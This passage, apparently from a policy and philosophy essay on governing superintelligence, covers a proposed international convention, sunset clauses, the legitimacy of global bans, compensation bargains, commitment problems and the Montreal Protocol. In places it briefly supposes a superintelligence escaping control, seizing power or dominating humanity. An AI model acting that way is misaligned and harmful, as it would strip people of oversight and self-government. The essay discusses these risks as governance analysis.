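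4. **Treaties.** The delegates draft agreements on limits to AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

The panel should act before AI could seize power and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer put pressure on it. But it should wait until AI can help delegates deliberate and politicians can see that the explosion is close. MacAskill thinks that a sudden, agreed signal would be easier for politicians to act on than gradual change, and that the planned meeting would give experts a reason to draft proposals early.

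MacAskill argues that narrower treaties, including those on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, have done better than the League of Nations, the kind of toothless body critics expect a grand plan like this to produce. He also sees reasons for the leading country to stop. He thinks a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it, and that its own leaders might fear losing power in the upheaval. If the United States later became strong enough to ignore the treaties, it might keep to them anyway, or the treaties could move further development into an international project.

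MacAskill concedes more on speed. If the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, delegates might arrive too late, though an automatic pause would help. A leader less than a month ahead could lose its lead during a one-month pause. The United States is currently further ahead of China than that, so it should be able to pause for a month and keep its lead, but several extensions might erase it. A month would also give rivals more time to steal models, though MacAskill hopes they would prefer a seat at the convention.

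The alternative he takes most seriously is to regulate each problem now. He prefers the convention because delegates would know more by then and have better AI to help them. One reader of the proposal worried that the panel might announce an explosion that wasn't happening, or that everyone might wait for one that never came while gradual dangers built up.

Compared with the 1995 conference, the plan has a firm date but a weak penalty for missing it. If the delegates agree on nothing, American companies go back to work when the month ends. The plan would also give the United States most of the final decisions, because MacAskill doubts that it would accept anything else. The country best placed to build superintelligence would therefore lose the least from failure. AI already does a growing share of AI research, but no one has appointed the panel, so nobody has the authority to say whether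 the threshold has been crossed.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so people who want to keep a ban have to win a vote rather than just prevent a vote to repeal it.

The larger the required majority, the more it matters whether a ban expires by default. Suppose it takes two thirds of the votes either to lift a ban on superintelligence that has no end date or to renew one that expires after ten years. If support for the ban is between one third and two thirds, it continues in the first case and lapses in the second. Allowing renewal by simple majority removes most of this difference, because the ban then lasts as long as most voters want it.

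Some measures with sunset clauses have been extended, and others have lapsed. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has repeatedly extended it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in February 2026 because its terms allowed no further extension and the two governments had not agreed on a successor. Even a ban with a 90% chance of renewal each time has only a 59% chance of surviving five renewals.

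A review date does much less to force a decision than an expiry date. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to reconsider them by 1990. Changing them takes three quarters of the votes, and the zero limits are still in force.

The expiry of a ban on superintelligence might also start a race, because developers would know the date years ahead and could stockpile chips and plan their training runs. Negotiators could reduce this risk by making strict licensing, rather than unrestricted development, the default once the ban ends. But both sides would have less reason to agree before the deadline if failing to agree did them less harm.

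A sunset clause can also lead to a permanent rule. In 1995, the delegates used their one guaranteed decision to abolish the end date. A conference on superintelligence with the same powers could turn a 25-year halt into a permanent ban.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the default in another way. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections. A conditional permit for superintelligence could include a similar clause, letting one major government's complaint restore the halt. The clause would help only while developers could still stop, and a government that was losing the race could abuse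 it.

### Who could certify the two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence does not say who would certify the "broad scientific consensus" on safety and the "strong public buy-in" it requires. WHO's members made the destruction of smallpox stocks depend on a similarly open-ended research condition, and after fifteen years they still have not agreed that scientists have met it.

Whether a survey showed a scientific consensus would depend on how large a majority was required. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% presumably thought the risk was lower. If consensus required only that most AI researchers put the risk below 10%, they had already reached it in 2023, but they were far short if it required nine in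 ten. It would also be strange to say that superintelligence could be built "safely" with a 10% risk of extinction.

The choice of scientists could matter as much as the required share. If 90% of 1,000 qualified researchers at AI companies were satisfied with a safety plan, and 40% of 500 qualified researchers elsewhere were, the overall share would be 73%. Excluding the company researchers for their financial interest would cut it to 40%, but would also remove many of the people who know the systems best. The scientists would also need to judge a particular design, since they can't sensibly agree that a superintelligence will be safe before anyone has described how it would be built.

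Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that rely less on counting opinions: a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A track record is easier to check than opinion, but researchers could build it only on weaker systems. Somebody would still have to judge whether the methods would keep working on a far more capable one.

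Public buy-in is no easier to measure. American support for a halt depends so heavily on the question asked that a pollster could largely choose the result. A referendum would at least produce an official answer on a known date, and it could ask about a specific plan after scientists had reported on it. "Strong" suggests more than a bare majority, perhaps 60%. The Statement doesn't define "public", so a vote of Americans alone might be enough, or every country might have to vote.

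Then someone has to declare that both conditions hold. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Either country might withhold agreement until its own project was ready, or both might agree too early because they wanted the military and economic benefits. Aguirre proposed in September 2026 that every country should license AI companies. The burden of proof would be on the companies, which would have to guarantee that their systems were safe and controllable before developing them and again before releasing them. But if each national regulator decided for itself, the most lenient one could let a company build superintelligence.

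A treaty could separate the factual finding from the decision. An independent scientific panel would report every two years, say, and governments would then have six months to hold a recorded vote on whether the conditions were met. Governments could still vote no for bad reasons, but they would have to do so openly, by a deadline, and in response to published evidence.

### Whether a vague demand is worth making

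Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with enormous power. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that he objected most to the condition that the ban be lifted only once superintelligence was shown to be safe, because he could not see how the necessary research would proceed under the ban. He said he would have stayed silent if the text had said "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

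The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that many of them care about a problem before they work out a policy. He also asked why Ball assumed such an oppressive version of such a policy. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that laws on child labour are far easier to enforce.

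The history of child labour gives each of them some support. Campaigners did demand limits on child labour before the details were settled, but Britain had a parliament that could settle them. The Factory Act of 1833 set a minimum age of nine for most textile mills and appointed inspectors. Campaigners against superintelligence have no world parliament to work out the details of what they demand.

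A reader of the same article raised a different objection, asking whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions. Inventors did not need such permission, so history can't show whether they would have obtained it. But if the conditions are too strict for any technology to meet, the ban is permanent in practice. To answer that objection, the Statement's defenders would have to say what evidence would satisfy them.

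## Whether a global decision can bind peoples who reject it

Nobody could opt out of a global decision on superintelligence the way Britain left the European Union. If superintelligence were built, people who objected would face the same risk of extinction as people who agreed. Under a worldwide ban, a patient with an incurable disease would lose any cure it might have found, and moving abroad wouldn't help. Even the fairest vote would leave many people living with a decision they had opposed, so the winners would need to justify imposing it.

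In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call an institution legitimate if it has a right to rule. People have a moral reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. The institution need not be perfectly just, because people disagree too much about justice to require perfection, and they need working institutions to make the world more just.

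### Consent and equal votes

Traditionally, international law binds a state only with its consent, so a treaty banning superintelligence would bind only the countries that join it. A country that wants to build it usually needs nobody's agreement because, as Guzman explains in *Against Consent* (2012), states may do whatever international law does not forbid. A country upstream, for example, can often pollute a shared river until it agrees to stop. Customary law sets some limits, and in 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged land in the United States. But no tribunal could award damages if superintelligence caused human extinction. The consent rule therefore gives more protection to a country that wants to build superintelligence than to the countries its project might destroy.

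Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, defends the rule of state consent as a response to reasonable disagreement among democratic states. If well-informed democracies disagree in good faith about superintelligence, none of them has an obvious right to impose its answer on the rest.

That defence doesn't extend easily to dictatorships. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring every state's consent would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". A weak democracy's consent may not be fully voluntary either. Many countries joined the World Trade Organization because staying out would have cost them too much, and a country that relies on imported chips might sign a ban on superintelligence for the same reason. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that a global institution is illegitimate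 without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. That presumption would count against a ban, or an international project to build superintelligence, if most such democracies rejected it, but one democracy's dissent would not be enough to defeat either.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought some states could be bound without their consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, he held that when enough states, with a large enough population, adopt a code of practice, the others have at least a provisional duty to join. The duty holds only if wider adoption would make those states and the international order more legitimate. A ban on superintelligence covering most of humanity might meet this test, but a government that considers superintelligence safe would deny that the ban improved anything.

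Another reason for losers to obey, according to democratic theory, is that they had an equal say. The philosopher Thomas Christiano doubts this would work globally, because countries have unequal stakes in most decisions and some groups would probably lose every time. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also rejects global democracy, because he thinks countries do not yet depend on each other enough to need a common legal order that greatly reduces their sovereignty. His argument is weaker for superintelligence, since each country's survival might depend on what the others do.

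Giving everyone an equal vote does less to justify an irreversible decision than a reversible one. Voters who lose an election can usually try to reverse the result at the next one, but people who voted against building superintelligence might not get another chance.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify anyone in subjecting their will to someone else's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the two main conditions of his answer, the service conception. First, people must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by following their own judgement, as a passenger does by obeying the captain in a storm. Second, the matter must be one on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself, which excludes choices such as whom to marry. On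 this account, authority can be justified without consent or a vote.

Suppose several governments would each rather stop together than race, but none can safely stop alone. A body that could get them all to stop would help each one do what it already had reason to do. Under Raz's conditions, the body could have authority even over a government that had voted against creating it. If the body couldn't make the others comply, it would lose that authority, because stopping alone would help nobody.

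Under Raz's test, an institution can also have authority over some states and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could use the test to argue that the United States is exempt from rules on the use of force that bind weaker countries. A poor country might likewise claim that a ban on superintelligence harmed it too much to be binding.

The theory applies less well to a decision to build, because developers can endanger people without giving them any orders. They would be claiming authority only if they also told others not to interfere with the project. A country would then have to consider whether standing aside was the best way to protect its people.

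Raz adds that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani doubts that they always can. The forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI ranged from 0.12% to 20%, so a government could not easily tell whether an international body judged the danger better than its own advisers did. Some people would also say that humanity must decide for itself whether to create a superior mind, even if it decides badly. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test misses what makes a democratic authority legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund similarly warns against inferring that someone who knows best therefore has authority over others.

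Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution's legitimacy by several criteria. It should not persistently violate basic human rights, it should follow its own procedures, and it should provide benefits that no available alternative would greatly exceed. Because outsiders can't easily check these things, it should also publish information, justify its controversial decisions and let critics challenge its goals. An inspectorate enforcing a ban could do much of this, though it would have to keep some dangerous research secret. A joint project to build superintelligence would have to keep more secret to prevent theft. If it built something nobody could control, critics could no longer change the project's goals.

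### Freedom from domination

A dissenter might object to someone's power even if that person never misused it. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without their permission or control, whether or not it ever does so. The subjects of a benevolent despot may live well, but only as long as he chooses to treat them well.

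A company or government that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else even while curing their diseases. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the same reasoning to a benevolent superintelligence that governed people directly. Such a system would dominate them unless they could effectively contest its decisions, which might be impossible if they couldn't understand its reasons. This is a serious objection to building superintelligence over people's protests, and solving the technical problem of safety would not answer it.

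A ban can also create domination. *Legitimate International Institutions* warns that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, as states can dominate their citizens. Inspectors who could close any data centre without giving reasons would have that kind of power. Governments know how to limit human inspectors through courts, budgets and fixed terms of office, but they have no comparable experience of limiting a superintelligence.

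### Imposing a chance of death

Rost reports an argument that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. If people had an absolute right not to face any risk they hadn't accepted, nobody could drive, since every driver endangers pedestrians. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker right, under which others may expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because pedestrians rely on ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive. With superintelligence, a few developers would create a risk for everyone and might keep most of the gains.

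The size of the risk also matters. Britain's workplace safety regulator suggests that an industry should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, even for the good of society. It treats a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is about 1 in 64,000 a year, between those limits. The worried group's 20% is about 1 in 350 a year, nearly thirty times the upper limit.

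Regulators designed these limits for accidents that leave most people alive. A 10% chance that everyone dies gives each person the same risk as the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of humanity. But only the first could leave no survivors to help each other or learn from the mistake.

Possible gains can make a risk easier to justify, but not to everyone. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or add ten years to each person's life. An 80-year-old who expects to live eight more years would gain on average if the risk were below about 56%, but for a 20-year-old who expects to live 60 more years, it would have to be below about 14%. At a risk of 20%, the older person would gain on average and the younger would lose, and developers couldn't build it for just one of them.

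A gamble may require consent even when the odds are good. Surgeons can operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because they can presume that she would agree, but they may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. This is a difficulty for Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery, because the people affected can consent or refuse, and they disagree with each other. Respecting one person's refusal means denying the operation to another who wants it.

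### Risks imposed and benefits withheld

The main reason to think that denying someone a benefit is less serious than harming them is that people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved. The British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to rescue five people. He may pass by one person who also needs help, but he may not run over a man trapped on the road. Buchanan and Keohane criticise "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must provide something merely because it can. A sick person's need for a cure doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to build superintelligence.

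The best reply is that a ban stops others from helping, which goes beyond withholding help. Someone who holds back a willing rescuer arguably kills the drowning man, whereas someone who fails to throw him a rope lets him die. A government that stopped developers from creating a cure would be more like the person holding back the rescuer. Poor people could object to a ban on the same grounds if superintelligence offered their best chance of escaping poverty.

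This reply would be very strong if the rescue endangered nobody else. In 2007 a US appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to experimental drugs that regulators had not approved. The patients could object that they were risking only their own lives. Most people accept that an ambulance may speed, because the patient's need is urgent and the danger to others is small. The danger to others would be much greater with superintelligence, which would put everyone at risk.

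The difference between imposing a risk and withholding a benefit favours a ban while the danger is substantial, but this argument weakens as research reduces the danger. If superintelligence became as safe as an ambulance, a continued ban would let patients die to spare others a very small risk. Supporters of a permanent ban would then need a different argument, such as one about domination or human dignity.

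### Peoples whose governments do not speak for them

Indigenous peoples have a recognised claim to be consulted separately from the states that govern them. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007, governments should seek their "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws that may affect them. This means asking without pressure, before the decision, and with an honest account of the consequences. The declaration is not legally binding, and many governments deny that it gives anyone a veto. In 2009 the UN's special rapporteur, James Anaya, took a middle position, arguing that a significant, direct impact on indigenous peoples creates a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent. Human extinction would clearly count as a significant, direct impact.

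Consent can be worth very little without those safeguards. In 1946 an American naval officer asked the people of Bikini Atoll to leave so that the United States could test nuclear weapons there "for the good of mankind". They agreed, but they were living under American military rule and thought they would soon return. Some went back in the 1970s, but the US government moved them out again in 1978 because of the radiation.

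The UN counts about 476 million indigenous people in some 5,000 groups. If each group independently had a 99.9% chance of consenting to a proposal, the chance of all of them consenting would be less than 1%. A veto for each people would therefore block almost any change. Governments could still owe every people a genuine consultation and a public answer to its objections.

Nobody can consult the Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean and drive away visitors. Building superintelligence would expose them to a risk of extinction for benefits they have shown no sign of wanting, while a ban would barely affect them. Pettit's theory is hard to apply to such cases because it defines a people as those a state rules, although he would count a tribal authority as a rudimentary state. The Sámi, whose homeland spans four countries, would mostly have to speak through governments that other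 groups dominate.

Undemocratic governments claim to speak for their citizens but do not answer to them. Leaving the decision to democracies would not solve this, because it would exclude the 1.4 billion people in China, who would face the same risks. Buchanan and Keohane also point out that democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners' interests. *The Domination of States* argues that outsiders who dominate even an unrepresentative state also dominate its people. A dictator's refusal is poor evidence of what his people want, but that does not entitle foreign governments to decide for them.

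Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) nevertheless favours having a coalition of democracies run a project to build highly capable AI. One reason is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. People who want a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to rule the world, though. The paper also proposes offering excluded countries major benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty. But if the project became as powerful as Forethought thinks possible, those countries could not enforce its promises.

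### Enforcing a ban

A ban that governments could ignore would hold back only the cautious ones. The UN Security Council can authorise force against a government, but Guzman points out that it has no forces of its own and cannot order anyone to fight. Powerful states might act without the Council. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) found that in antitrust, climate change and terrorist financing, governments increasingly bypass formal agreements in favour of informal and unilateral measures, which often place some states clearly above others. A ban on superintelligence might work the same way, with a few countries refusing to sell chips to any government that rejected it.

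Broader sanctions can hurt people who had no say in their government's policy. In the 1990s the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food, partly to prevent sanctions from causing malnutrition. Buchanan and Keohane report that more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The moral case for this is self-defence, which doesn't require the other side to intend harm. If a driver wrongly believes that his brakes work, people in his path may still stop him, but only with necessary and proportionate force.

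Suppose a strike would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 83 million lives on average, but had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people. The strike would be disproportionate, because it would kill 100 million people on average. If it reduced the risk by ten points, it would save 830 million on average, more than it would kill. The government ordering the strike would be relying on its own disputed estimates. Force can also fail, as when Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme after Israel bombed one of its nuclear reactors in 1981.

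Governments could make enforcement easier to justify by agreeing to it in advance. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, look for ways to supplement the Security Council's decisions about military force. Under a similar arrangement, a country joining a ban could authorise specific penalties against itself in case a later government broke it. This would not justify penalties against a country that never joined. To justify those, other governments would have to rely on self-defence or a theory of authority that does not require consent.

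A body strong enough to enforce a ban might itself become dangerous. Kant feared that a world government would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Raz shared his doubts about world government, but thought that largely sovereign states could accept binding regulations from international organisations. A ban could follow that model at first, because only a few companies make advanced chips and inspectors don't need an army. Separate bodies could inspect, judge and punish, with a court to review their decisions. But inspectors would probably need more power the longer the ban lasted, as developers learned to train powerful AI on smaller, more widely owned computers.

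Allowing people to build superintelligence might concentrate power much faster than a ban would. Forethought argues that the first project to match human abilities could become a de facto world government if its AI then improved quickly enough. People who fear an oppressive authority therefore have reason to limit how long a ban lasts and what its inspectors can do, but no clear reason to prefer building.

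### Whether unanimity avoids the problem

If a global decision required everyone's agreement, nobody would have to obey a rule they had voted against. Guzman objects that only changes that benefit every affected state could pass, and that some states would hold out for concessions. From the seventeenth century, a single deputy could block decisions in Poland's parliament, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do it.

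Even a rule requiring unanimity overrides people, because a single veto keeps the default in place. The veto can prolong either the risk from superintelligence or a ban on building it, and the people harmed have not agreed to that result.

A unanimity rule cannot settle whether superintelligence should be allowed or forbidden by default. Under one version of the rule, nobody may build it without everyone's consent. Under another, nobody may ban it without everyone's consent. Both versions give every objector a veto, but they lead to opposite results. The choice between them has to rest on a moral argument that some people will reject.

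The strongest such argument is that imposing a deadly risk is usually worse than withholding a benefit. As long as the danger is substantial, this means that those who want to build superintelligence must justify doing so, and it can support a halt even if some countries object. But it doesn't support giving every objector a permanent veto, which would let one government keep a ban in force after nearly everyone else had accepted that superintelligence was safe.

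## Compromise and compensation in place of a single verdict

A government that could veto superintelligence might prefer to let a project go ahead in return for a later start, stricter tests or a share of the income. Each side would get something without having to prove the other wrong.

### What people could divide

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that many international disputes are really all or nothing. They usually involve several issues, so each side can give way on one and gain on another, or one side can pay the other. Although superintelligence either exists or it doesn't, people could bargain over when to build it, which safety tests it must pass, where the computers are located, who owns it and who gets the income. They could also reserve parts of space for different ways of life.

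Compromise is easier when there are several issues because people care about them unequally. Imagine that patients' groups want superintelligence ten years sooner, which is worth 60 to them, and slightly prefer private ownership, which is worth 10. Trade unions value public ownership at 60 and a ten-year wait at 10. If they split the difference on both issues, each side gets 35. If the patients get the early date and the unions get public ownership, each side gets 60.

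Even people who favour a pause could bargain over when it should start. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session with Fin Moorhouse, one contributor argues for pausing at once. Another would rather wait two years, and guesses that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI can help with the problems the pause is meant to solve. The first contributor might give up an immediate pause for a longer one later, if developers could be trusted to stop then.

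Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that rivals can make a deal over a prize they cannot split by drawing lots for it. Suppose control of superintelligence is worth 100, two governments have equal chances of winning it, and a race would destroy a fifth of its value. Racing is then worth 40 to each on average and a fair draw is worth 50, but the loser of the draw could still race.

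The danger is harder to divide, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the whole world wherever it was built.

### What agreement would cost

Suppose building superintelligence is worth 100 to its supporters and costs its objectors 60, and nobody may build it without the objectors' consent. Any payment to the objectors between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off, and a payment of 80 splits the surplus equally.

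| | Supporters | Objectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supporters build and pay 80 | +20 | +20 | +40 |
| Supporters build and pay nothing | +100 | −60 | +40 |

Building superintelligence without compensating the losers passes a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under their test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Governments rely on similar reasoning when they approve a road or an airport. People who lose from one project may gain from the next, so most may gain overall. That defence is weak for superintelligence, because the losers could not count on a later project to make up for their loss.

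In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose the payment. His solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measuring each from what that side would get without a deal. For a payment of *t*, the product is (100 − *t*)(*t* − 60), which is largest when *t* is 80. If the supporters could instead earn 30 from tool AI, they would refuse to pay more than 70, and Nash's solution would fall to 65, even though the objectors would lose as much as before.

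The default matters even more. If anyone may build without consent, as now, the objectors have to pay the supporters to stop. Stopping is worth only 60 to the objectors, but the supporters would want at least 100, so the two sides make no deal and the objectors lose 60 instead of gaining 20. The objectors may not even be able to offer 60, since a farmer who would want $50,000 to accept a danger may not have that much to spend on preventing it.

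Both sides also have reason to exaggerate. Objectors who would accept 60 might demand 105 and wreck a deal that would have helped everyone. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Their result applies when neither side knows what a deal is worth to the other and gains are possible but not certain.

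### Moral trade

People can also make deals because their values differ. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to the poor. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

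Moral trade can work even between opponents. In Ord's second example, two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to opposing sides of a gun control campaign agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. An AI company and a campaign for a ban could do the same with their lobbying budgets if they both valued some other cause. In 2012 a website called Repledge tried to match donations to America's two main parties and redirect them to charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

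Ord sees trust as the main practical obstacle. Each party has to believe that the other is keeping its side of the deal and would not have done the same without payment. Inspections, or money held by a third party, can help with the first problem but not the second. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks without being paid to, so paying for that delay would have made no difference.

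Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to stop. Ord imagines someone starting to eat meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to give it up. In the 2000s, chemical factories earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some appear to have made more of it so that they could destroy more. A fund that paid countries to close superintelligence projects might tempt others to start them.

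### Dividing the future

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection will make people's values converge, and place more hope in trade. They imagine a majority with ordinary moral views and a minority of total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, each group gets nearly everything it wants.

Such deals work best between people who want different things. One group may want planets to live on, while another wants to leave beautiful regions untouched. Some people may want resources soon, while others don't mind waiting. The same society may also satisfy two groups, as when people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom create one with plenty of both. Trade does much less for people who want as much as possible of the same resources for incompatible purposes. For example,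 worshippers of two rival gods may have less to offer each other than either group could offer an environmentalist.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that for compromise to work, power must be spread widely enough that people with different values have something to bargain with. Majorities must not ban things that only minorities value, and people must be able to enforce agreements and prevent threats. Bargaining early may also help, because someone who would be satisfied today with a long, comfortable life might want ever more galaxies once they had it.

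They think superintelligence could make these trades easier by finding good deals with little effort and enforcing contracts that nobody could break. But people bargaining over whether to build it would have only ordinary treaties and courts.

In the discussion thread, Moorhouse suggests a trade might be possible between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who would welcome a worthy AI successor. Humans might keep the solar system, for example, and leave distant stars to AI. But he also says people shouldn't expect binding space treaties to hold. The AI would have to respect the boundary too, so such a deal could not replace the work of making superintelligence safe.

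### When payment cannot compensate

Some objectors would refuse any amount of compensation, for example because they believe that God forbids building a superior mind or that nobody has the right to risk humanity's survival.

Even people who do accept money for danger might want more than the world could pay. US regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, based largely on the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. At that rate, a person would want about $15,600 to accept the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% risk of extinction. All 8.3 billion people would together want roughly $130 trillion, slightly more than the world produces in a year. They would want about 180 years of the world's output to accept the worried group's 20% risk.

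These sums are only a rough guide. Most of the world's workers accept danger for far less pay than Americans do, but basing the sums on their wages would value their lives less. The sums also leave out later generations, but if superintelligence went well, cures and longer lives would count towards the payment.

Compensation for extinction would also have to be paid in advance, because afterwards there would be nobody to receive it. In a 2017 bet that dealt with this problem, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030.

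A developer could also pay objectors in advance, but most of its money would come only after it succeeded. It could borrow, though lenders who feared extinction would want a very high return, since they would get their money back only if humanity survived. An early payment would help people only if they lived long enough to use it.

### Promises from a newly dominant builder

A developer or government that promises to share its gains later may by then be too powerful to need anyone's goodwill. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He compares rivals in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly usually have reason to be honest, because a cheat loses future business, but the gunslingers have no such reason because a victim cannot retaliate.

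Powell explains when such a promise fails. Suppose two countries share 100 a year. Either could start a war with an even chance of taking everything, but war would permanently destroy a fifth of the total. Fighting now is worth an average of 40 a year to each. If one country expects superintelligence to make its victory certain, it will later be able to take 80 by force. It would then accept no less, leaving its rival at most 20. The rival does better by attacking now, even though a lasting equal split would have given it 50.

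More generally, if both countries care enough about the future and war destroys a share *d* of what they are dividing, a deal fails when one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). In the example, the limit is 25 percentage points. A sudden rise of 50 points would break the deal, but ten rises of five points might not, because the countries could adjust their shares after each one. Slower AI development could therefore allow bargains that a sudden leap would make impossible.

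*Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. To reduce that risk, the leading country could give its rival something it couldn't easily take back, such as joint control of the computers or a copy of the model. A copy would also give more people the chance to misuse the model. None of these concessions would help if the superintelligence became dominant instead of its owner.

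### Threats

A country might threaten to build a dangerous superintelligence unless others paid it not to. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he thinks are worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse off than if Alice had never been involved.

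Such threats could undo most of what people gained from trade. Someone might think that using resources to cause suffering does 100 times as much harm as using them to create happiness does good. If 99% of the future's resources went to happiness and 1% to carrying out threats, that person would consider the result slightly worse than nothing. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people who are unwilling to make them may lose most of their resources to people who do.

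Moorhouse and MacAskill think preventing threats is worth trying hard for, even at considerable sacrifice, but are unsure whether a legal system could do it. They note that there is little public research on threats, partly because learning about them may make people more likely to use them.

People may also disagree about what counts as a threat. If nobody may build without consent, objectors who ask for 80 are offering consent they are entitled to withhold, but someone who thinks developers are free to build would see the same demand as extortion.

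### Treaties that paid for restraint

Governments have successfully paid each other to give up a dangerous technology. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay for more expensive refrigerators. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to cover their extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members, which gave them another reason to join.

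The parties have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Since 2016 they have also agreed to cut HFCs, which replaced many of those substances but warm the climate. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC cuts in 91 developing countries, about $1.9 million each. Giving up superintelligence could cost a country much more than switching refrigerants.

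Every three years, the parties decide how much to put into the Multilateral Fund. Paying in instalments protects donors if a country cheats, but it also lets donors pay less after other countries have replaced their equipment. The fund received $540 million for 2021–2023, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*, and almost $1 billion in the following round, according to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*. For 2027–2029, experts estimate the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, or 41% to 57% of the estimated need, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless calls the sum adequate.

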